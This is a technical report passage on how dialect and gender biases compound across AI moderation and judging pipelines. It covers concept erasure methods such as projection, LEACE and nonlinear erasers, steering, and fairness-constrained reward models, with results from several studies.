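A panel can still be worthwhile. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations together checked product labels better than any one of them did alone, even though they amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member.

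### The same people rejected everywhere

Correlated errors can exclude one person from every opportunity even if each decision-maker's overall error rate is low. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues measured this in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) by dividing the share of people whom every model fails by the share expected if failures were independent. If three models each fail 10% of people, the expected share is 0.1%. If all three fail the same 1% of people, the ratio is 10.

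Researchers trained models to predict outcomes such as employment and health insurance from US census data. Models trained on the same sample generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same population. Sharing a pretrained model had less consistent effects. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch shared more failures than models built on CLIP, the opposite of what the researchers expected. But linear classifiers trained on frozen CLIP features shared more failures than retrained CLIP models did, and the researchers found the same pattern with a language model. Many embedding-based monitors also use frozen features.

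Shared failures were much less concentrated by race than by individual. In the census data, the ratio for racial groups was close to 1. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the group version of the measure isn't very sensitive. If groups A and B had equal numbers of messages and false positive rates of 2% and 4% at each of three stages, the ratio would be only 1.33.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job, as ranked by its model. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were probably poor fits for the job, and the researchers didn't break the results down by race or gender.

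The simulation also produced an argument for shared models. When each firm could hire one person and each applicant could take one job, applicants who were hired got jobs they preferred if every firm used the same model. The strongest candidates received many offers and could choose between them. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a match about twice as likely under a single model and seven times as likely when firms chose at random. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) goes further and questions whether using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of systemic exclusion at all.

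These benefits depend on firms competing for a limited number of people. Content moderation has no equivalent, since a platform that blocks one person's harmless post doesn't have to publish someone else's.

### One tool in several roles

A tool's bias can multiply when a developer uses the same tool to filter training data, guide training, and select outputs, because the tool scores new material at each stage. If two copies of the tool check the same message, the second adds no further disparity. If the developer also uses the tool to grade the finished model, the grade will improve as the bias grows.

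The toxicity classifier Perspective has filled several of these roles. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it and found that 29 used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Researchers also used its scores to label new toxicity datasets, then compared classifiers trained on those datasets with Perspective. If Perspective removes African American English from a corpus, a model trained on the rest will probably write less of it and so get a better toxicity score from Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured the size of this effect.

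Toxicity grades can depend heavily on the version of the tool that assigns them. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a standard set of prompts with a newer version of Perspective, and the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

Image reward models have the same range of uses. *Bias at the End of the Score* tested what happens when they steer an image generator. The generator starts from random noise, and the researchers adjusted that noise step by step to raise the reward, leaving the generator unchanged. The initial noise produced, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor", which doesn't specify race or gender. After optimisation with the reward model HPS, 89% of images of non-White people had changed to images of White people, according to an automated classifier. The figure was 76%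 for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Images of White people nearly always remained images of White people.

Optimising for a lower score mostly preserved the original race, so altering the noise alone does not explain the shift. The exact figures are less certain because the classifier used CLIP's embeddings, and HPS and the CLIP score are also based on CLIP.

Steering with the reward model PickScore also raised the share of images that a classifier labelled as not safe for work, by 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 for images of men.

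In matched images, HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest, even for prompts such as "dishonest". A developer who used HPS as a filter, a training signal and a selector would apply that preference three times. The experiments didn't measure the combined effect, because the researchers didn't train a generator on the scores. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) similarly reports that reward models that developers use to guide, fine-tune and evaluate image generators favour attractive faces, whatever the caption.

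### Feedback loops

Disparities compound when a model's output becomes training text for the next model or judge. Suppose group B starts with 10% of the text, each new model reproduces the mix it learned from, and every round passes through the three filters, which together keep 73% of other text and 51% of group B's. Group B's share falls to 7.2% after one round and 1.9% after five. The decline would be faster if a judge trained on this shrinking share became less accurate on group B's writing and then filtered the next round. Adding new human text slows the decline. If half of each round's input is human writing in which group B has a 10% share, group B's share after filtering levels off at about 5.6%.

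Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a loop of this kind without the filters. They trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 occupations, used it to generate new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated this for five rounds. They measured bias with a score based on the difference in how well the model recognised an occupation from men's and women's biographies.

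| Round | Gender gap, model completes human openings | Gender gap, model writes from examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

When the model completed the openings of human biographies, the gap widened by almost half. Existing stereotypes grew stronger as the model became increasingly good at recognising female nurses and male professors. Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. In the first round, the gap increased by 2.7 points, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 42.1% to 42.0%.

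In the second column, where the model wrote whole biographies from three examples, the gap rose for two rounds and then returned almost to its starting value. By then the model's knowledge test score had fallen to 24.6%, about what guessing would give, so the gap may have narrowed because the model was performing poorly for every group. A second experiment restarted from the original model in every round, and its gaps ended at 17.9 and 18.9. Synthetic text therefore raised the gap in three of the four conditions, but the figures vary from round to round, and larger models may behave differently.

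### Dialect at every stage

Yang makes the broadest argument that disparities accumulate, in *The Dialect Tax*. African American English tweets needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than their Standard American English versions. Pretrained models also predicted the dialect less well. Their average loss was 0.56 higher on a logarithmic scale, so a typical token was about 1.75 times less probable.

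Yang then compared gradients, the changes to a model's weights that a text would cause in training. Two versions of the same problem in different dialects had less similar gradients (0.35) than two unrelated problems in Standard American English (0.57). Deleting 15% of the characters had about the same effect as changing the dialect. This suggests that training a model on text in one dialect may teach it less about the other than their shared meaning would imply. But the unrelated problems shared a formal style, which could make their gradients similar even though their content differed.

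Changing how models split words, an early stage of the pipeline, did not consistently narrow the accuracy gap between dialects. When Yang made nine models process text one character at a time, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four. This is evidence that word splitting does not explain the whole gap.

Yang's experiments support the claim that differences exist at every step, but not Yang's stronger conclusion that bias accumulates at every step. Yang trained no models, so the study can't show how a difference at one step affects the next. The reward results are a particular problem for the stronger conclusion, because the favoured dialect depended on the task.

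### Biases that cancel and people who review

Stages with opposite biases can offset each other. If one tool wrongly flags 2% of group A's messages and 4% of group B's, and a second, independent tool does the reverse, a system that blocks any message flagged by either tool has a false positive rate of 5.9% for both groups. Dwork and Ilvento point out that a designer can deliberately build a fair system from parts that look unfair. Accidental cancellation is less dependable, because it ends when an operator updates either tool, and it can hold on average while failing for particular users. For example, if a reward model favours one dialect on algorithm problems and the other on planning problems, the two biases don't offset for someone who only asks about algorithms.

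*Fair Pipelines* (2017) examines whether a later decision can correct an earlier one. It can't if a filter has already deleted the document. A later correction can also restore a group's total without reaching the people who lost out. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, sellers of household goods outbid a job advertiser for new mothers' attention, so too few women see the job advert. The advertiser then raises its bids for women in general until equal numbers of men and women see the advert, but the additional women are mostly not new mothers.

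Human review is the most common safeguard, and people judge somewhat independently of one another. On Kohli's measure, human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. Bias also varies between human decision-makers. Bommasani and colleagues cite a field experiment in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of racial bias in interview decisions, so applicants rejected by those firms have better chances elsewhere.

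How human review affects disparity depends on how reviewers treat each group. Suppose reviewers check every message the three-tool chain blocks and reverse 80% of the false alarms. The false-alarm rates fall from 5.9% and 11.5% to 1.2% and 2.3%, so far fewer people have harmless messages blocked, but the ratio is still about two. If reviewers are worse at recognising harmless messages from group B and reverse only 60% of its false alarms, its rate is 4.6% and the ratio rises to almost four. Telling reviewers the likely dialect may help, as it did with annotators of tweets. Reviewers who see only flagged messages can't reduce misses.

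### Measuring a whole pipeline

None of these studies follows one group's writing through data filters, a reward model, a guard model and a judge to measure the combined disparity. Several measure a single link. Demir and colleagues trained a chatbot on a reward model's scores and found that it learned to answer demographic groups differently, while Proskurina and colleagues measured the link between a model's output and its training. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* audited a moderation pipeline, but its subgroup results were inconclusive. The arithmetic shows only how far disparities could compound in a working service.

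An operator could measure the part of the pipeline that handles live messages by sending labelled messages from each group through the full chain, recording the final decision, and running every tool on every message even after an earlier one had blocked it. The extra verdicts would show which errors the tools share and what would happen if the operator replaced one tool. Testing the training stages takes much more compute, because the developer would have to retrain the model with one filter or reward model changed.

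## Removing group information from embeddings

An operator who finds a dialect gap in an embedding-based monitor may prefer to change the embeddings, because retraining a pipeline is expensive. Concept erasure alters embeddings to stop a classifier from predicting an attribute, such as gender or dialect, from them. The operator then trains the monitor on the altered embeddings and leaves the encoder unchanged.

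### Projection debiasing

The simplest method removes one direction. In their work on word vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated a gender direction *u*, a vector of length 1, from the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he". They then replaced the vector *x* of every word that is gender-neutral by definition with

*x*′ = *x* − (*x*·*u*)*u*.

The dot product *x*·*u* measures how far the word leans towards one gender, and the formula subtracts that component, so *x*′·*u* is zero. A further step made each neutral word equally distant from both words in each of dozens of gendered pairs. Words such as "mother" and "queen" kept their gender.

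The correction also changed some links between neutral words. Before the correction, the five occupations furthest towards "softball" on a line from "football" to "softball" included receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Afterwards, infielder, major leaguer and investigator replaced those three.

An operator could apply the same formula to dialect. Let *s* denote the average shift in the embedding between the two versions of a matched pair. If *u* points along *s*, projection reduces this average shift to zero, so the average gap *w*·*s* is zero for every linear monitor. Individual pairs can still have gaps in either direction, and the result doesn't extend to nonlinear monitors, such as the small neural network that the Singapore government uses.

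### Gender in the neighbours of neutralised words

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether projection had removed gender from the word vectors or only set one measure of it to zero. They took the 500 neutral words that leaned most towards each gender before the correction and used a clustering algorithm to sort the corrected vectors into two groups. The algorithm received no gender labels, but its groups matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the uncorrected vectors.

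They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words with a strong gender lean and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the original lean of 88.9% of the words after correction, down from 98.3% before correction. They repeated both tests on a second method, which trains word vectors from scratch and concentrates gender information in a single number that users can drop. Clustering recovered the lean 85.6% of the time, and the classifier recovered it 96.5% of the time.

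The reason is that projection barely changes the similarity between two neutral words. For words with vectors *x*₁ and *x*₂, the new dot product is

*x*₁′·*x*₂′ = *x*₁·*x*₂ − (*x*₁·*u*)(*x*₂·*u*).

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.50 and each has a gender component of 0.2 (invented figures). Projection lowers the dot product by 0.04, to 0.46, and rescaling both vectors to length 1 raises it to 0.48. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours are still words such as "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A hiring classifier trained on biased decisions could learn to penalize some of these words and extend the penalty to the rest.

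These tests used the words most strongly associated with one gender, which are the easiest to sort. They also measured whether a word's original gender association could be recovered, not whether any tool treated people worse. Some of the similarity that remains after gender information is removed is legitimate. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for reasons unrelated to gender, so a removal method that separated them would damage the embedding.

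### Is partial removal still useful?

Incomplete erasure can still reduce harm. A probe (a classifier trained to recover the attribute) measures what a monitor could learn from the embeddings, but the monitor may use much less. In the formula from Isley and colleagues, the share *p* of label bias that a model passes on depends on how clearly the embeddings signal gender. If erasure lowered *p* from 0.91 to 0.5, gender would still be easy to detect, but the model would pass on 45% less of the label bias.

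Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, gradually erased dialect from embeddings of tweets and trained classifiers to label each tweet happy or sad. Happy tweets were equally common in African American English and Standard American English, but before erasure the share labelled happy differed by 10.8 percentage points. The gap was 6.7 points when probes could identify the dialect 75% of the time, 2.8 at 65%, and 2.4 at 55%, which is close to chance. Most of the improvement came while dialect was still fairly easy to detect. Sentiment accuracy fell by less than a point over the whole process.

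Partial removal is dangerous when an operator mistakes it for complete removal. Projection sets *x*·*u* to zero by construction, so anyone who measures bias by *x*·*u* will always report success. Any group information left in the embedding also matters more when the labels are biased, because a flexible classifier can use it to fit those labels better. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) warn in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that too little erasure can give a false sense of protection.

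### LEACE and linear guardedness

Projection removes a direction estimated from a few word pairs, but a classifier may still find gender in another direction. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues published LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which guarantees that no linear predictor can recover the attribute from an embedding better than a constant guess. This property is called linear guardedness. He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that embeddings have this property for two groups exactly when both groups have the same mean embedding.

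If both groups have the same mean embedding, a linear predictor of group membership can do no better than a constant under a convex penalty for errors, such as squared error. With equal means, any linear score has the same average in both groups. Because the penalty is convex, using that average for everyone does at least as well within each group as using the individual scores.

LEACE computes

*x*′ = *x* − Σ^(1/2) *P* Σ^(−1/2) (*x* − μ),

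where μ is the mean embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix. Reading from the right, the formula centres the embedding, rescales it so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, uses *P* to pick out the one direction in which the group means then differ, undoes the rescaling, and subtracts the result. Of all linear corrections that equalise the means, this one changes the embeddings least in squared distance. With two groups it removes a single direction, out of 768 in many encoders.

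Linearly guarded embeddings can still fail a matched-pair test. LEACE equalises the two groups' average embeddings in its fitting data, where the groups' messages may differ in topic as well as dialect. The direction it removes can therefore differ from *s*, the shift caused by dialect alone, and a linear monitor may still give the two versions of a message different average scores. Projecting out *s* closes the average matched-pair gap but can leave the groups' overall average embeddings different.

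The guarantee also does not cover nonlinear predictors. Suppose an embedding is a single number, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability for group A and always 0 for group B. Both groups have a mean of 0, so the embedding is linearly guarded, but a classifier that uses the distance from 0 identifies the group every time.

Neural networks can also recover erased attributes from real embeddings. He and colleagues used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from four image encoders' embeddings of celebrity photographs. On new photographs, linear probes recovered the erased attribute with an average AUC of 54% to 55%, depending on the encoder, while small neural networks reached 86% to 90%. An operator who checked only with a linear probe would conclude that the attribute was almost gone.

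Researchers have extended the guarantee to some nonlinear predictors. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier projection methods that protect against quadratic predictors or one chosen family of curved ones. Its own method removes group differences in a set of statistics the user chooses, so it too can miss differences those statistics don't capture.

### Nonlinear erasers

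An erasure method can prevent every predictor from inferring group membership only if it gives both groups the same distribution of embeddings, not just the same mean. Three recent methods attempt this.

LEOPARD, introduced by Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, also uses projection but learns which directions to remove. It searches for the projection that makes the groups' distributions most alike, and the user chooses how many dimensions to keep. LEOPARD works better if LEACE removes the linear signal first.

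Obliviator, a method from Akbari and colleagues, passes embeddings through a series of small neural networks. Each network reduces the statistical dependence between the embeddings and the attribute being removed, and a calculation after each one brings out the information useful for the task. Users can run it with or without task labels.

Simai and colleagues trained an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder produces the erased embedding, and the decoder rebuilds the original from that embedding and the person's group. Because the decoder already has the group, the encoder can discard group information without making the reconstruction worse, and a penalty on statistical dependence pushes it to do so.

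All three teams tested their methods on a collection of online biographies, where they tried to erase gender and the task was to predict occupation. The table gives results for embeddings from BERT, an older Google language model. Always guessing "male" would be right about 54% of the time.

| Method | Gender predicted correctly | Occupation predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No erasure | 99% | 80% |
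| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 56% | 66% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54% | 54% |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the others from a comparison by Simai and colleagues. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable because the teams used different probes, and the choice of probe can affect whether erasure appears to have worked. In one of Akbari and colleagues' experiments with a simpler eraser, neural network probes predicted gender no better than chance, while another kind of classifier was right about 80% of the time. The neural networks did about as well after the researchers compressed the same embeddings, which shows that the eraser had left in gender information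 that the networks had at first failed to learn.

The accuracy lost to erasure also depends on the encoder. Using embeddings from a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, Simai and colleagues could still predict occupation with 76% accuracy after erasure, while accuracy at predicting gender fell to about 57%. Akbari and colleagues also lost less accuracy with the DeepSeek model than with BERT, and suggest that more capable models separate gender from occupation more cleanly.

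Erasure narrowed the differences in how classifiers treated men and women, but didn't eliminate them. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured how often a classifier recognised each occupation in men's and women's biographies. Before erasure, the typical gap (a root mean square over occupations) was 15.6 percentage points. LEOPARD reduced it to 10.4 when it kept 350 dimensions, and accuracy fell by about 7 points. Keeping only 50 dimensions reduced the gap to 8.2, but accuracy fell by 25 points. In Akbari and colleagues' tests, Obliviator reduced the gap on BERT embeddings from 15.7 points to 4.6.

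LEOPARD did less well on dialect. On a balanced set of tweets, it had to discard all but 15 dimensions to lower dialect accuracy from 88% to 57%, and sentiment accuracy fell from 76% to 70%. Two older nonlinear methods lowered dialect accuracy to 54% and kept sentiment accuracy at 74%. The gap between dialects in how often the classifier recognised each sentiment fell from 15.0 points to 5.1 with LEOPARD and to about 7 with the older methods. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that a linear projection is poorly suited to attributes that the encoder represents nonlinearly.

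Simai and colleagues prove that their approach can remove an attribute completely and preserve all other information, but only if that information is statistically independent of the attribute. They note that erasure doesn't guarantee fairness, partly because an attribute can be related to content that matters for the task. For a monitor, this happens whenever one group's messages are labelled harmful more often than the other's.

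### Equal averages overall or within each label

An eraser can be designed to equalise the groups' average embeddings over all messages, as LEACE does, or within each label, so that the averages match for harmless messages and also for harmful ones. He et al. proved that if harmful messages are more common in one group, no useful linear monitor can meet both conditions.

The proof is short. Suppose a monitor's linear score meets the second aim, with an average of *m*₁ for harmful messages and *m*₀ for harmless ones in both groups. If a share π of a group's messages is harmful, the group's average score is *m*₀ + π(*m*₁ − *m*₀). Subtracting group B's average from group A's gives

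difference = (π_A − π_B)(*m*₁ − *m*₀).

Linear guardedness over all messages requires this difference to be zero. So either the two groups have equal shares of harmful messages, or *m*₁ equals *m*₀ and the average score no longer distinguishes harmful messages from harmless ones.

Suppose 30% of group A's messages and 10% of group B's are harmful, and the monitor's average score is 0.8 for harmful messages and 0.2 for harmless ones in both groups. Group A's overall average is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.38. Group B's is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.26. The difference is 0.12, which equals the difference in harm rates (0.2) times the difference between the average harmful and harmless scores (0.6), as in the formula.

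An eraser could close this gap by lowering every group A score by 0.06 and raising every group B score by 0.06. If scores for each group and label are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the monitor flags scores above 0.5, the error rates change as follows.

| | False positives, A | False positives, B | Misses, A | Misses, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before erasure | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
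| After erasure | 3.6% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 3.6% |

The monitor had equal error rates for both groups before erasure, but not after. Group B's false positive rate is now three times group A's, even though group B sends fewer harmful messages. Real erasers may not shift every score by the same amount. They can also equalise the groups' average scores by making the gap between harmful and harmless messages wider in one group than in the other, but then too the groups' scores no longer match among messages with the same label.

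A more powerful erasure method doesn't avoid the problem. He and colleagues proved a second version of the result for embeddings that are fully independent of the group, which is what the nonlinear methods aim for. Researchers in fair classification already knew this result as a conflict between two definitions of fairness.

To measure how much erasure harms performance, He et al. used 19,237 chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the label and the presence of a chest tube as the attribute to erase. The two are closely linked because doctors use tubes to treat collapsed lungs. A lung was collapsed in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUC for collapsed lungs from 91% to 73%, and the classifier became worse at detecting treated cases than untreated ones. Probes could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an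 AUC of 77%.

He and colleagues then changed LEACE to remove only the differences within each diagnosis. The AUC for collapsed lungs recovered to 87%, and tubes were no easier to detect within a diagnosis than after ordinary LEACE. On the celebrity photographs, the change helped mainly when the label and the attribute were strongly associated, and the average improvement wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

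These experiments used images and studied privacy, so applying their results to text monitors is an inference. The algebra holds for any embedding, but the loss from removing group information could be larger or smaller for text. Some evidence on text comes from another version of Akbari and colleagues' tweet experiment, in which they made one dialect more common among happy tweets and the other more common among sad ones. The difference in label rates in the table is calculated from their mix, assuming equal numbers of happy and sad tweets.

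| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Difference in label rates between dialects | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | Accuracy when probes identify dialect 55% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 points | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 20 points | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 40 points | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 60 points | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Erasing dialect reduced accuracy by less than 1 point when the label rates were equal and by almost 15 points when they were furthest apart, as one would expect from the proof. Akbari and colleagues instead attribute the larger loss to the skewed sample, which gives the eraser a poor estimate of how dialect and embedding are related. Both effects may contribute.

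In ordinary traffic, the conflict could be tiny. If 2% of group A's messages and 1% of group B's are harmful, the scores in the example need to move by only 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.006, in total. But operators fit erasers on labelled datasets, where the share of harmful messages can differ far more between groups, as it does in HateXplain for sentences that mention marginalised groups. Fitting the eraser on a sample with the same share of harmful messages from each group should avoid most of the conflict, if the labels are right.

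### When the labels are biased

Equalising averages within each label assumes that the labels are accurate. Suppose 10% of each group's messages are truly harmful, but annotators wrongly mark another 20% of group A's messages as harmful. The label rates are again 30% and 10%, even though the true rates are equal.

A monitor unaffected by the annotators' bias might give an average score of 0.8 to truly harmful messages and 0.2 to truly harmless ones. Its overall average is 0.26 for both groups, so it meets the first aim. Among messages labelled harmful, however, its average is 0.8 for group B but only 0.4 for group A, because two thirds of group A's messages with that label are harmless. The monitor therefore fails the second aim even though it is accurate. An eraser that equalised averages within labels would have to raise group A's scores relative to group B's, which would build the annotators'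 bias into the embeddings.

The better target depends on why the label rates differ. Equalising the overall averages is right if the whole difference comes from biased labels, and equalising them within labels is right if the difference is entirely real. If only part of it is real, for example when the true rates are 20% and 10%, equalising the overall averages removes a real difference, while equalising within labels preserves a false one. Isley and colleagues reject orthogonalisation, another way of removing gender from embeddings, because it equalises predictions across groups and can penalise qualified applicants from one group.

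An operator can't tell which case applies from the embeddings or the original labels. For dialect, the operator could ask speakers of African American English to relabel a sample from both groups, then compare the new label rates with the old ones. Labels are known to be biased against the dialect, so at least part of the difference between the groups in existing datasets is probably false.

### Removing names before embedding

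Operators can also remove names, pronouns and similar cues from the text before embedding it. This requires no group labels or fitting, and it stops the monitor from reacting to the cues themselves. It also works well with similarity thresholds. If two copies of a film summary differ only in the names of people and countries, replacing those names with standard placeholders makes the copies identical, so their similarity is 1. However, using one placeholder for everybody hides who did what to whom.

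The main weakness of redaction is that it leaves other cues in place. Isley and colleagues could still predict gender from their masked applications, and they conclude that redaction is sound in theory but can fail in practice. Even so, in the study of synthetic résumés, redaction greatly narrowed, but did not close, the gap between how many of the best men and how many of the best women the models selected.

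Redaction does little to reduce dialect bias, because no single word in "My manager been on my case all week" identifies the dialect. An operator would have to rewrite the message in Standard American English, and any rewriting errors would affect only people who write in that dialect.

### Replacing embeddings with rubric scores

Isley and colleagues propose replacing general-purpose embeddings with scores on criteria written by experts. For the master's programme, they drew up hundreds of items on topics such as coursework, grades, work experience and the content of recommendation letters. Language models scored every application on each item, and the researchers trained their predictive models on those scores.

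When the training labels favoured men, the rubric reduced the disparity between men and women and improved the quality of the admitted class. The formula suggests two reasons. A grade or a record of relevant work carries less information about gender than a full text embedding, so *p* is lower and the model passes on a smaller share of the label bias. A good rubric can also record qualities that admissions officers value and the embeddings miss, so gender is less useful to the model as a proxy for them.

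In this test too, the added label bias depended only on gender. If real evaluators overrate a criterion that favours men, such as a particular kind of work experience, a rubric that includes that criterion will preserve their bias. The study also covers only one admissions programme. Isley and colleagues mention content moderation as another field with unreliable labels, but they did not test a rubric there.

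A moderation rubric might include questions about whether a message threatens someone, demeans a group, or quotes an insult in order to condemn it. Because these questions concern what the message does, a monitor built on the answers should depend less on vocabulary. But an LLM judge answers them, and it may mistake African American English for hostility, as annotators have. If it does, training on biased labels could lead the monitor to give extra weight to the question affected by this error.

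The rubric makes this kind of failure easier to find, because an operator can run matched pairs on each item and see which scores change with dialect. But it is much slower than embedding-based monitors, which are attractive for their speed. Scoring even a few items requires a language model to read every message, whereas a linear monitor needs only one embedding and a dot product per message.

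## Correcting judges and reward models, and testing whether it worked

Concept erasure edits embeddings before another classifier uses them. Judges and reward models take the text directly as input, so operators have to change the instructions, the activations, the training or the threshold for acting on a score. Most of these corrections narrow the gap between demographic groups on the test that their developers chose. Bias can still remain, because a tool can stop reacting to the words "I am Black" and still mark down African American English.

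### Instructions to ignore style

The simplest correction is an instruction in the prompt. Jadhav and colleagues told their grading models to ignore style, but the models still took up to 1.9 points out of 10 off the rewritten essays. The researchers conclude that prompting can't fully override associations in a model's weights. But all 480 gradings included the instructions, so we can't tell from the study how much they reduced the penalty.

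Examples in the prompt may not help much either. Dorn and colleagues showed language models three labelled tweets before asking them to detect emotions. In one version, the tweets came with explanations by speakers of African American English. Average F1 changed by about a point at most, although the gap between dialects could have changed without affecting the average much.

### Steering activations

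*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests a correction that changes a model's activations while it runs. The researchers took tweets in African American English, had Gemini translate them into Standard American English, and split each version into an opening and a continuation. Six open models were given an opening and chose between the two continuations. They chose the continuation in the same dialect as the opening 76% to 89% of the time when the opening was in Standard American English, but only 30% to 44% of the time when it was in African American English.

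To find a dialect direction, the researchers ran 7,000 pairs through each model and averaged the difference in hidden states at every layer. They then looked for the layers that mattered most. They added noise to the dialect words, restored one layer's original activations at a time, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards African American English. In the four layers with the largest effect, they replaced the hidden state *h* with

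*h*′ = *h* + β*av*,

where *v* is the dialect direction scaled to length 1, *a* is the layer's share of the correction and β is the overall strength.

Steering raised the share of matching choices after African American English openings by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50% and 66%. Fine-tuning on matching continuations raised it by only 6 to 12 points, and prompting also raised it less than steering did. The share of matching choices after Standard American English openings fell by no more than 3 points. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics moved by at most 2.5 points. The clearest side effect was a 19% rise in Phi-3's perplexity on Standard American English, compared with less than 5% for the other models.

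These results mostly concern which dialect a model is more likely to continue in. The closest task to judging was labelling a tweet's sentiment. Steering raised the share of tweets that received the same label in both dialects by 4 to 14 points, but 14% to 37% still received different labels. Matching labels can also be wrong, since a model that called every tweet neutral would score perfectly on this measure. The researchers did not test steering on reward models or on judges that grade responses.

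### Training judges against known biases

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, trained judges to resist twelve biases, including those towards long answers, confident answers, and writers of a particular gender or race. For most of these biases, GPT-4o wrote extra wrong answers with the misleading feature, and the judge learned to prefer the right answer. The researchers then tested the judges on new pairs of answers containing the same twelve types of misleading feature.

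| Judge | Training | Correct without cue | Correct with cue | Correct verdicts overturned by cue | JudgeBench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | Ordinary | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | Against biases | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Against biases | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 58.3% |
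| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Against biases | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% | 56.6% |

The training reduced overturned verdicts by about half to two thirds. It also lowered scores on JudgeBench, a general test of judges, by 3 to 4 points, though the reward models did slightly better on some other benchmarks. Using a larger share of training pairs that targeted biases lowered scores further. When half of the pairs for the Qwen judge that gives written verdicts targeted biases, its score on RMB, another general benchmark, fell from 61.6% to 53.2%.

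Accuracy was also 5 to 6.5 points higher with a cue than without one, which suggests that the judges did not simply learn to ignore the cues. They may have learned that a cue marks the wrong answer, which would help on this test but hurt whenever a good answer is long or confident.

This training could make gender and race bias worse. It put identity cues in wrong answers, whereas the test put a statement such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" in front of the better answer. A judge that had learned to distrust such statements would mark down more good answers. The effect on gender and race is unknown because Zhou and colleagues report only an average over all the biases after training. Before training, gender statements overturned 9% to 35% of correct verdicts across 18 judges, and race statements overturned 13% to 55%.

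### Fairness constraints on reward models

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds a fairness constraint to the usual Bradley–Terry training. The method, FARO, needs a group label for each preference pair, which can come from annotations or a classifier. For each group, it computes the average probability that the reward model assigns to the annotators' choices. If the average is 80% for men and 70% for women, a penalty pushes the two figures together, and its weight grows while the gap exceeds the permitted limit. To save computation, FARO compares every group with one reference group, so with a limit of 2 points, two other groups could still differ by up to 4.

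This version of the constraint equalises agreement with annotators, so it doesn't remove a bias that the annotators share. If men and women both prefer replies in Standard American English, a reward model can agree with both groups equally and keep the preference. A second version, which Choi and colleagues call equalised odds, compares the model's confidence between groups, separately for correct and incorrect rankings. Under their definition, two groups could pass even if the model's error rates for them were quite different.

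FARO is guaranteed to leave only a small gap if training solves each step accurately, runs for enough rounds and has enough data. Apart from a constant, the last term of the bound is √(log(1/δ)/*n*), where *n* is the number of pairs in the smallest group and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. With δ at 5%, this term is 0.17 for 100 pairs and 0.017 for 10,000. The proof also assumes that the training problem is convex, which it isn't for neural networks, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to language models.

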